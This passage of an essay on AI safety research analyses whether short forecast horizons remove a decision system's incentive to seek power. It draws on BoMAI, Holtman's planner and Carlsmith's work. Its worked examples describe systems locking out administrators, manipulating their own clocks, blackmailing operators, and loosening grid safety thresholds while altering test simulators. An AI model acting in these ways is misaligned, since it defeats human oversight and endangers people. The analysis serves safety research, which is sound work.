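# How the time horizon of a forecast target affects power-seeking when actions are chosen by their forecasts

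## What it means to choose the action with the best forecast

In AI safety research, a predictor is a system that gives probabilities for outcomes and does not itself choose actions. A weather model, for example, gives a 70% chance of rain but does not decide whether anyone takes an umbrella. To make decisions with a predictor, someone only has to list the available actions, get a forecast of what would follow from each, and take the action with the best forecast. The predictor still only predicts, but the arrangement as a whole now picks actions for their consequences, much as an agent does. A long-standing worry about capable agents is that they would gather resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. Whether this worry also applies to choosing actions by forecast depends on what is being forecast, and in particular on how far into the future it extends.

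Some researchers want to build advanced AI in roughly this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its central Predictor estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Separate, inspectable code, called the scaffold, queries the Predictor and handles the acting. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a small example in which a scaffold, working toward an assigned goal, proposes deploying a software patch. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers misalignment arising inside the Predictor. It does not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside their scope, so it matters what a scaffold maximizes.

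### The selection rule

Call the set of available actions A. The target, Y, is the quantity whose forecast the procedure makes as large as it can: this week's sales, say, or whether a patched server is running an hour from now. For each action a, the predictor supplies a conditional forecast, written E[Y | a], which is the expected value of Y given that a happens. The selection rule is then:

chosen action = the a in A that maximizes E[Y | a]

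If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, E[Y | a] is the probability of a yes given action a. Suppose three candidate patches would leave the server running with probabilities of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.70. The rule selects the second. It would do so even if that patch cost ten times as much or deleted everyone's email, because Y measures only whether the server is running. The rule can select only from the patches on the list.

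Economists studied this arrangement with human forecasters before AI researchers took it up. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits Hanson with the term "decision markets", and Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of someone who bases decisions on expert forecasts. In the version that *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes, each possible action has its own prediction market, and a decision rule uses the resulting forecasts to choose an action. The simplest is the MAX rule, which always selects the action with the highest predicted probability of the desired outcome and is equivalent to the formula above with a yes-or-no target.

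The forecast must take the candidate action into account. A forecast of how things usually go gives every action the same score, however accurate it is. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that wherever different actions lead to different outcomes, a predictor that ignores the candidate action has an error no amount of training can remove. The forecast must also be about what the action causes, a condition that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) state for the general form of the rule in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. For example, big fires draw many engines and do a lot of damage, so a predictor that has only learned the pattern in fire records will forecast more damage when ten engines go out than when one does. A rule that minimizes forecast damage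 will then send one. Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that forecasts based on patterns in the records agree with forecasts of what the action causes when the predictor takes the full state of the situation into account and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the result.

An action's forecast also depends on assumptions about what happens next, including what the system itself does. Madapathi's planner tries out each candidate action at the first step and simulates the following steps with no further action. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) instead defines the best action as the one that gives the highest chance of success if optimal behaviour follows it. The same action can score very differently under the two assumptions, and the difference matters more when the system chooses repeatedly.

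A predictor with a stake in its own accuracy can lead the rule to choose the worse action. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. With honest forecasts, the rule chooses the first action. But a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score (minus the squared gap between forecast and result) can then expect only −0.25. If it instead reports a 20% chance of success for the first action, the rule switches to the second and the expected score rises to about −0.19. Nobody checks the false forecast against a result, because nobody takes the first action. Scientist AI's training is meant to remove this stake. With an honest predictor, the preference for one outcome over another comes entirely from the forecast target, and the dispute over horizons is mainly about that case.

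*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, breaks agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A good predictor has intelligence, and a selection rule whose choices are carried out adds the other two, so the combination is an agent by this definition. The same paper warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a company that uses four separate systems. One predicts what a plan would do to long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and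 ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. Together the systems plan how to raise earnings, even if none of them is individually trying to.

### Four things called "horizon"

Carlsmith's company has a long-run target. The suggestion that a shorter horizon would make it safer could mean several things.

The most direct meaning of "horizon" is the date at which someone measures the target, such as sales on Friday or sea level in 2100. If the target adds up results over a period, the last day that counts sets the horizon. Here, "horizon" without qualification means how long after the action events still count toward the target. Forecasters sometimes shorten it on purpose. Boeken and colleagues cite work on Covid-19 that used short horizons, over which new public-health measures would hardly affect the predicted numbers.

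A discount factor does something similar more gradually. It is a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), and the score multiplies each result by γ once per step of delay. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the results at each step, the target is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ... With γ = 0, only the present step counts, and the system is myopic in the strictest sense. With any larger γ, every future step has some weight. With γ = 0.9 per day, a unit of output ten days away is worth 0.35 today, and one a hundred days away is worth almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.90 and 0.37.

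People also use "horizon" for how many steps ahead a system plans, which is three in Madapathi's experiments. This planning depth can be shorter or longer than the time horizon of the target. A chess program may search two moves deep or twenty, but in both cases the target is who wins the game. A predictor may not step through the future at all. For example, it can return a single number when asked what a company will earn in ten years if it signs a contract today. A system that chooses actions by such forecasts is choosing by ten-year consequences, however few steps ahead it plans.

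The last time span to distinguish is how long the system keeps running. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, includes the agent's lifetime as a parameter of its model. That agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards, so its target covers its whole lifetime, which may be one reason people confuse the two. But a system can run for much longer than the period its target covers. For example, a program that schedules trains could stay in service for thirty years while making each choice based only on the delays forecast for the next hour.

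### Horizon and locality

Proposals for safer targets often ask for them to be both short-term and local. A local target measures a small, specified part of the world, such as the result of one task. A target can have either property, both, or neither, because locality limits how much of the world it counts and a short horizon limits how much of the future.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
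| **Local target** | Whether one patched server is running an hour from now | Whether the seal on one nuclear waste vault is intact every day for the next century |
| **Wide target** | How many homes in the country have electricity tonight | Average life expectancy worldwide a century from now |

A local target restricts what counts as success without restricting the means, which makes the vault a difficult case. Its target concerns only a single seal, but many things could happen to that seal in a hundred years. Guards would help protect it, as would money to pay them, a say in the local planning laws, and influence over anyone who might one day want to dig there.

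### Power, interference and instrumental convergence

Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whether through resources, through access, or because nobody can stop you. Guards, money and influence are all forms of it. Carlsmith similarly describes power as something that helps many kinds of agents with many kinds of objectives, and suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has.

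Power-seeking is choosing an action because it gains or protects power that the target rewards later. When the chooser is a rule that compares numbers, one workable test of "because" is to remove the added power from the forecast, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the action still ranks first. If it does, the power was a by-product. Harmful choices are not always power-seeking. In Carlsmith's example, a system runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not hacking into extra computers or resisting its removal.

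Interference is stopping people or other systems from changing what the target measures. If the target is whether the patch is still in place in an hour, locking a colleague out of the server so that she cannot undo the patch is interference. Interference can occur with or without power-seeking.

The worry about both rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. Carlsmith, following Bostrom and Omohundro, lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A selection rule can favour such means even though it has no self to preserve. If more of Y follows when a certain machine stays on, actions that keep it on get higher forecasts. A small version of convergence has appeared in training. OpenAI had two teams of AI agents play hide and seek in a simulated room and rewarded them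 only for staying hidden or for spotting the hiders. The agents learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends partly on how much effort it takes to gain power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A numerical example is the easiest way to see how large the return has to be, and how soon it has to arrive, to justify the effort.

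### A worked example

A machine produces one unit of output per day. At the end of each day there is a 1% chance that something stops it for good. On the first morning, the selection rule chooses between two actions. The machine can start work at once and remain at risk, or it can spend two days preventing the stoppage and then start work. The second action loses two days' output but removes the risk from the first day onward. The target is total output over H days.

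Take working first. The first day's unit is certain. The second day's arrives only if the machine survives the first evening, so its expected value is 0.99, the third day's is 0.99², and so on. The sum over H days is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99^(H−1) = (1 − 0.99^H)/0.01

This total never exceeds 100, however long the horizon. Prevention yields nothing for the first two days and is then certain to yield one unit a day, for a total of H − 2 (or zero if the horizon is one day).

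| Horizon in days | Work at once | Prevent stoppage first | Action with the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | Work |
| 10 | 9.56 | 8 | Work |
| 21 | 19.03 | 19 | Work |
| 22 | 19.84 | 20 | Prevent |
| 100 | 63.40 | 98 | Prevent |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 998 | Prevent |

The choice changes from getting on with the job to preventing stoppages when the horizon lengthens from 21 days to 22. The predictor, the rule and the machine stay the same. The target is local, covering only the output of a single machine, and does not include staying switched on. At 22 days, the expected loss from stoppages just exceeds the two units lost to prevention, and by 1,000 days the forecast output is about ten times as high with prevention as without it. Prevention also meets the test for power-seeking, because it would waste two days if it did not protect the machine from stoppages.

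The horizon at which the best action switches from working to prevention depends on the 1% daily risk and the two days prevention takes. For small risks, it is roughly the square root of twice the days prevention takes divided by the daily risk, here the square root of 2 × 2/0.01, or 20 days. If the risk is 10% a day, prevention wins from a horizon of 8 days, and if it is 0.1%, from 65 days. Using a discount factor γ instead of a cut-off date gives the same pattern. Working is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ) and prevention γ²/(1 − γ), and the two are equal at a γ of about 0.935. At 0.9, working wins by 9.17 to 8.1, while at 0.99, prevention wins by 98 to 50.

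The scores depend on the assumption that the machine will go back to work after the two days. If the forecast assumed no further action, as Madapathi's planner does, prevention would score zero at every horizon. The example also doesn't specify what would stop the machine, and the forecasts are the same whether the cause is a worn bearing or the owner switching it off. Preventing the first is maintenance, which any sensible owner with a month of orders would want done, while preventing the second is interference.

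People hold three views about choosing actions by their forecasts. The first is that short, local targets remove the incentive to seek power, because the benefits of power would come too late or in the wrong place to count. The second is that short targets are not enough to remove it. The third is that long-run targets are needed, because so much of what people want takes years to arrive. People disagree about what the theorems about horizon show, what happens when the target includes a term for side effects, whether including a long-run judgement in a one-step score brings the long horizon back, and whether short horizons stay short when the system chooses repeatedly.

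## The view that short, local targets leave nothing to gain from power

Spending two days protecting the machine from stoppages helps only if the target runs long enough to make up for the lost time. People who think that short, local targets remove the incentive to seek power extend this reasoning to resources such as money, allies and access. These take time to acquire, and a system that is acquiring them is usually doing less of what the target measures. If the target closes before they become useful, seeking power only worsens the result. A rule that takes the action with the best forecast will then avoid it, and nobody has to list the forbidden kinds of power in advance.

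With a strict cut-off date, even an enormous return makes no difference. Suppose that gaining some form of power costs c units of the target today, brings nothing for d days, and then brings g units a day. Over a horizon of H days, the net gain is:

g × (H − d) − c if H is greater than d, and −c otherwise

If gaining the power uses up two units and yields nothing for the first 30 days, a ten-day target scores two units lower with it than without it, whether the eventual return is one unit a day or a million. This isn't guaranteed with a discount factor. At a γ of 0.9 per day, a return of 1,000 units a day that starts in 30 days is worth about 424 units today, far more than the two units used to gain it. The argument therefore works best for targets with a fixed cutoff.

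Carlsmith has doubts about relying on myopia but thinks it might well help. Longer horizons leave more time to gain and use power that people aren't readily handing over. They also make it easier to justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well for months so that developers will deploy the system. Carlsmith adds that myopic agents are more likely than others to give up a form of power once they are done with it, rather than want to keep it for a very long time. For example, a system might borrow fifty extra servers for a calculation due in an hour. After that hour, the servers add nothing to the score, so the target gives the system no reason to defend them against an administrator who wants them back. It also gives no reason to return them, so someone may still have to reclaim them.

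Making the target local can also help, because controlling a distant port adds nothing to the result of a task that nobody at the port can affect. The most fully worked-out design of this kind combines locality with a short horizon by ensuring that any effects outside one room come too late to affect the target.

### BoMAI's sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It is a reinforcement learner, which learns to choose actions that bring high reward, a number people supply to indicate how well it is doing. A very capable reinforcement learner could get high reward by doing the task well, but also by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping anyone from taking it back. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information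 Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue that AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal agent, would seize control in this way if it found a means to.

BoMAI chooses by forecast too. Its world-model, which plays the part of the predictor, gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that would follow each possible action. BoMAI then follows the plan with the highest expected reward for the current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps, m:

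E[r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₘ | plan]

Each reward is between 0 and 1, and rewards in later episodes have no weight at all. An episode goes like this:

1. A human operator starts the episode inside a room that also contains the computer, and the only door locks.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. The button ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero.
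4. The operator goes out and can tell others what BoMAI wrote. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

The computer has no connection to the outside world, and every episode has a time limit. The operator is there to judge results rather than to act as a guard, because some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda, have no automatic scoring method.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 60 BoMAI could persuade the operator to install copies of it on thousands of computers. The operator would have to leave the room to do this, and pressing the button to leave sets the last 40 rewards to zero. The episode's total then can't exceed 60, while a plan that keeps the operator in the room and satisfied could earn up to 100. Waiting until the last step to ask would avoid this loss, but BoMAI still wouldn't gain anything, because the copies would start running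 only after the last reward that counts.

This argument is meant to apply even to a system that understands the outside world. Cohen said in an interview with Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, that a sufficiently intelligent BoMAI would understand how its actions affected the whole universe, but effects beyond the room would have no bearing on its choices. The design also leaves the agent useful. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less. They expect it to do far better.

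BoMAI can still gain from power inside the room, because the operator supplies its rewards. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer later and try again. For instance, they suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal from the last one.

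They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards, because nothing outside counts toward its reward. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing. But people consult such a system in order to act on its advice, so doing nothing means giving up that benefit. An operator who is unknowingly carrying out a harmful plan also wouldn't see any need to stop.

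### What the world-model has to get right

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this room "properly unambitious", meaning that interventions in the outside world are in fact useless for raising its reward. They distinguish this from how the agent will behave, because BoMAI chooses actions using a world-model that it has to learn. If the model wrongly predicts that outside power would raise its reward, BoMAI will pursue that power, however secure the door is.

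More experience corrects many such errors, but not all of them. The rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which someone could alter after the episode. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI has seen, so its experience can't show which is right. But they can lead to very different plans. Under the second model, BoMAI might expect more reward if it tricked the operator into starting a process, after leaving, that would change the stored numbers to ones. BoMAI would then have a reason to influence what happens in the outside world after the episode.

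Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a program that has only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, while an episode is running. Between episodes it has unlimited memory and can compute what has happened outside. Before any evidence comes in, a model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 0.5, a model that needs twenty more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. If β is 0.1, the fraction is 10⁻²⁰.

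The idea is that a model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut. A model in which rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving has to track both the room and events outside. The penalty should then favour models that predict the episode's rewards without using outside events. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions.

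Their safety theorem rests on three assumptions. The true environment must be among the world-models that BoMAI considers. Nobody must have tampered with the computer running the algorithm. And every model that is accurate enough but not benign must need more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Given these assumptions, the theorem states that as β approaches 0:

P(from some episode onward, BoMAI's world-model is always benign) → 1

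The theorem means that, with a harsh enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly settle on a benign model eventually and never leave it. It doesn't establish how many episodes this takes. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends the rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but a single dangerous error during this period would be enough to cause harm.

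The assumption about memory most needs evidence, and there is little. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning. For each, they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average agents and compared its width with the number of variables describing the environment. Larger environments tended to have larger networks. A pendulum with three variables needed a width of 8, and a walking robot with 24 variables needed 400, or 1,600 on difficult ground. But this compares unrelated tasks, using networks built to act well, while the assumption is that an accurate predictive model of one room always needs more memory if it also covers the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest testing an environment that strictly contains another.

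Nobody can run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. It is useful as an existence proof of a highly capable agent that, under stated assumptions, would eventually have no use for power over the outside world. It also shows how much the designers had to add to a short horizon to get this result.

### A short planner without a room

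Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, keeps the short horizon but doesn't confine the agent to a room. His short-time-horizon agent acts in the real world indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, it uses what it has learned to simulate the next N steps, finds the plan with the highest expected reward over that period, and carries out the plan's first action before planning again. Holtman calls the simulated world counterfactual because the designers deliberately make it inaccurate, with no reward after N steps even though the real world continues.

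Holtman gives two main reasons why this might be safer. First, the agent will never start a plan to build new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. This makes oversight easier, because people can ignore such plans when predicting where an action might lead. Second, a safe reward function is easier to write, because getting the value of a far-future event wrong has no immediate effect on what the agent does. Holtman also makes the more game-theoretic point that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness in an all-out fight.

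The right N depends on how soon power becomes useful in the agent's environment. In the earlier machine example, with one step per day, an agent looking ten days ahead would choose work every morning, while one looking 22 days ahead would begin with prevention. Holtman's first benefit concerns investments whose returns come after N steps, so it doesn't protect against those with earlier returns. The agent also chooses again at every step, so its N-step window keeps moving forward, which makes the combined effect of a long series of choices harder to predict.

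BoMAI and Holtman's agent both use the horizon for safety, but only BoMAI needs a building that contains its effects until the score is final. Holtman's agent can run a factory or answer customers directly, which makes it far more convenient. Cohen acknowledged to Kraus that a boxed agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency, and that this would be a drawback for some applications.

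### A proposal to bar long-term planners

If long horizons are what make power useful, regulators could restrict them directly. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the central example. The article argues that if an advanced system's objective is to maximize its reward, and people may withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop.

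The case for an outright ban depends on a problem with testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, which it might take. They could fake the opportunity, but an agent capable enough to recognize the test would have reason to behave well until it was over. Cohen told Kraus that years of successful tests on weaker agents would therefore be little evidence of how agents that can recognize the tests would behave. He accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but thinks nobody yet knows how to build one and be confident that it is safe. He would relax the rules once the science improved.

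Cohen would write the definition into law and use measurable proxies for how capable a system is. The proposal also includes strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would make reporting mandatory. The definition may be hard to apply to a system that chooses actions by forecast, because its preference for one plan over another comes from the selection rule, which may be only a few lines of code. A regulator who inspected only the large, expensive predictor could easily miss the part that made the system a long-term planner.

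Later proposals about AI agents use different criteria. *Position* (2025), which also addresses existential risk, argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a bill on AI agents. The draft aims to promote innovation, accountability and competition in the market for agents, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

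### Which of BoMAI's conditions an ordinary forecast target meets

Most people who choose actions by forecast won't have a sealed room. They will ask whether a server will be running in an hour, or what a shop will sell this week, and then carry out the action with the best forecast. BoMAI's argument applies in full only if outside effects can't reach the target before it closes, the system can't move the closing time, and later events can't change the result. The predictor must also get all of this right, since actions are chosen only by their forecasts.

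| Condition | BoMAI | Whether a patched server is running in an hour | A shop's sales this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside effects can't reach the target in time | Yes, if the room is secure | No, because people and programs elsewhere can reach the server | No, because the customers are outside |
| The system can't move the closing time | Yes, because leaving only ends the episode early | Only if the clock is out of its reach | Usually, because the week ends on a calendar date |
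| Later events can't change the result | Only if the target is the reward the operator gives | Yes, if the check happens once, on time | Not if refunds or corrections count |

Even for BoMAI, sealing the room is a serious engineering project. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass, another between the boxes, and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. The design assumes, among other things, that information can travel only by matter, light or gravitational waves. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

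A horizon of ten steps is short only if the steps are short, so it matters which clock measures them. Carlsmith notes that a system might find ways to stop and start its own internal clock. If the target is a server's status when a counter on that server reaches 3,600 seconds, an action that slows the counter gives the system more time. An external time signal makes this harder, and for a weekly sales figure the calendar is usually enough.

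An ordinary forecast target can have an advantage over BoMAI in specifying when a result becomes final. A reinforcement learner has to infer from experience what its reward represents, so it can confuse the typed number with the stored number. Someone who asks a predictor for a forecast can state the target in words, such as "the server answers a request at 3 p.m. today", and whether that statement is true doesn't depend on what the log shows next week. But the predictor has to actually evaluate that statement, and one that learned from past logs may in effect forecast the log instead. Sales targets are harder to define because refunds arrive for weeks. The shop could use the figure in the till at closing time on Saturday, but then an action that brings in sales on Saturday and refunds on Monday would score well.

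Careful wording can therefore do much to fix the closing time and the result, but it can't seal the channel. The 2021 paper shows how much depends on the seal with a variant of BoMAI whose target is close to a forecast. Instead of receiving a reward, this variant is scored on the operator's prediction. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types in the probability that it will happen. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. If the event happens, BoMAI scores −0.11 if the operator said 90% and −0.69 if the operator said 50%, so it does best by helping the operator predict well.

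The event may not resolve until long after the episode, which would normally give BoMAI a reason to make it come out as the operator predicted. The designers prevent this by having BoMAI forecast the record of resolved events as something its actions can't influence. BoMAI can then affect only the probability the operator types. Cohen and colleagues still warn that without the box, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

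A scaffold that patches servers has no box and couldn't do its job inside one, because its target measures what its actions do in the outside world before the target closes. Only the part of the argument about time still applies. Buying a data centre takes months, so it can't raise the chance that a server is running an hour from now, but changing an administrator's password takes seconds and could.

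## The view that a short horizon is not enough

People who doubt that short horizons are enough mostly accept that a shorter horizon makes power harder to justify, but they argue that some kinds of power can be gained quickly and easily enough to be worth it anyway. For example, changing a server's password could keep it running by locking out the one administrator likely to switch it off. They also argue that a short-term target can be the wrong target, and that a single action can do lasting harm whatever the system does next.

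### Power that is quick and cheap

In the machine example, prevention took two days, and the rule chose it only when the horizon was at least 22 days. If prevention instead takes 0.05 days (72 minutes), it yields H − 0.05 units over H days, while working at once still yields (1 − 0.99^H)/0.01.

| Horizon in days | Work at once | Prevent stoppage first | Action with the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
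| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Work |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.95 | Work |
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.95 | Work |
| 4 | 3.94 | 3.95 | Prevent |
| 10 | 9.56 | 9.95 | Prevent |

Prevention now wins at horizons of 4 days or more. It takes one-fortieth of the effort it did before, but this threshold is only five or six times shorter because it scales roughly with the square root of the effort. This is mildly good news for people who rely on short horizons. If gaining power takes a hundredth of the effort, they need a horizon about ten times shorter to compensate.

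A one-day horizon never favours prevention, but only because the machine in this example can't stop until the end of the day. If the same risk is spread evenly through the day, a target of total output over the next hour favours any prevention that takes less than about three-quarters of a second. Unlike a person, a program can do something useful in that time, such as change a password.

These calculations assume that time spent on prevention reduces output, but for many targets it doesn't. If the target is whether a server is running at 3 p.m., the time an action takes doesn't matter as long as it finishes by then. The patch has a 0.96 chance of leaving the server running. Suppose one percentage point of the remaining risk comes from an administrator who might shut the server down. Installing the patch and changing her password to lock her out then has a forecast of 0.97. If that combination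 is on the list, the rule selects it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires a system to keep operating, whether for an hour or a century, an earlier shutdown means achieving less of it. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives only "an incentive, not a prediction". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and disputes that an agent will pursue power just because power is useful to it. People, for instance, have scruples they won't abandon even for a large gain. This objection has less force against a selection rule, which has no scruples unless someone builds them into the target or the list of actions.

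Carlsmith gives a better reply in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. Carlsmith expects that seizing large amounts of power usually takes a fair amount of patience, and that many useful tasks are too short to encourage it, even in highly competent agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers some indirect support, arguing that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict what agents do when the agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Few one-hour tasks offer that chance. On this view, a short horizon rules out the most dangerous plans but leaves smaller problems like the password.

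Carlsmith adds that power-seeking has to be the best option overall, including the chance that it fails. Suppose an attempt to change the password might set off an alarm, and that security staff would then probably take the server offline, leaving only a 0.2 chance that it is running at 3 p.m. The attempt has the better forecast only if its chance of success is above

(0.96 − 0.2)/(0.97 − 0.2) ≈ 0.987

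When a target is already very likely to be met, gaining power can add little to that likelihood, and a failed attempt can reduce it a lot. Alarms and backups can therefore provide much of the protection against power-seeking that people hope to get from a short horizon. But if actions are chosen to maximize the probability of success, even a tiny improvement on 0.96 decides the choice. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded.

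A short-horizon system could also help someone with a longer horizon if the reward came soon enough. Carlsmith mentions "exotic" scenarios in which such an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon be rewarded for helping another AI gain power, but doesn't consider them central to the risk.

Agents can act far outside a limited task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents did this in a bounded cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, partly to learn how the scoring worked. These were trained agents rather than a predictor with a selection rule, so the incident is only weak evidence about what a rule with a short-horizon target would choose.

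The difference matters because training shapes an agent's goals only indirectly, while the designers of a selection rule write the horizon into the target, where other people can read it. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce agents that aren't myopic, though myopia may be easier to instil or check for than other properties. *Scheming AIs* (2023), also by Carlsmith, suggests that training could more easily extend a clean, separate goal about the current episode into a long-term one than build a long-term goal from a messy set of short-term habits.

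### Changing the clock

A time horizon written into a forecast target is reliable only if the clock that measures it is reliable. Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with the idea that a system might manipulate its own clock.

Whether a slower or a faster clock raises the score depends on the target. Suppose the target is the machine's total output until an internal counter reaches three days, and one available action makes the counter run at half speed. With that action, the machine runs for six days, and the forecast for working at once rises from 2.97 to 5.85. Over six days, the 72-minute prevention has an even higher forecast of 5.95, so slowing the clock also restores the incentive that the three-day horizon had removed.

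If the target checks the server once, when a counter reaches 3,600 seconds, the rule would get a higher forecast by speeding up the counter. A server with a steady failure risk that adds up to 4% over an hour has only about a 0.07% chance of failing in the first minute. If the counter reaches 3,600 within that minute, the forecast is close to 1, even though the server is no more reliable.

An outside time signal makes such tricks harder, but it doesn't limit how much a system can do before the deadline. Carlsmith points out that a time span short enough to be safe can stop being safe as systems become able to do more in it. An hour that is safe with today's software may not be safe with software that acts a hundred times faster.

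### A short target can still be the wrong one

Even if a system cannot gain power quickly or control the clock, its target may leave out something people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how an agent brought it about. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. A rule that selects actions by forecasting whether a server will be running has a consequentialist objective.

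One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electrical grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, though the agent needed only the access its job gave it.

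A shorter horizon could make this worse. Suppose the looser thresholds prevent several outages tonight but let a transformer overheat and fail a month later. A target that counts only tonight's outages includes the benefit but not the damage.

In the formal model, an agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to behave, and the environment then produces an outcome. The true reward, r\*, measures how much the designer likes each outcome, from −1 to 1. But r\* is too complicated to write down, so the agent uses a proxy, r̂. It knows how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂. This is the selection rule again, with policies as the actions and r̂ as the target.

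Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. One is that of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve.

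Alternatively, the agent may know the environment well but maximize a reward function that contains no information about what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. V̄ is the highest expected true reward from this kind of optimization. In the situations that concern Marklund and colleagues, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They set a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. Catastrophe in this sense can mean doing worse than an agent that knows nothing, and it doesn't require that anyone die.

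Their main theorem gives the least information that a designer must supply to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D

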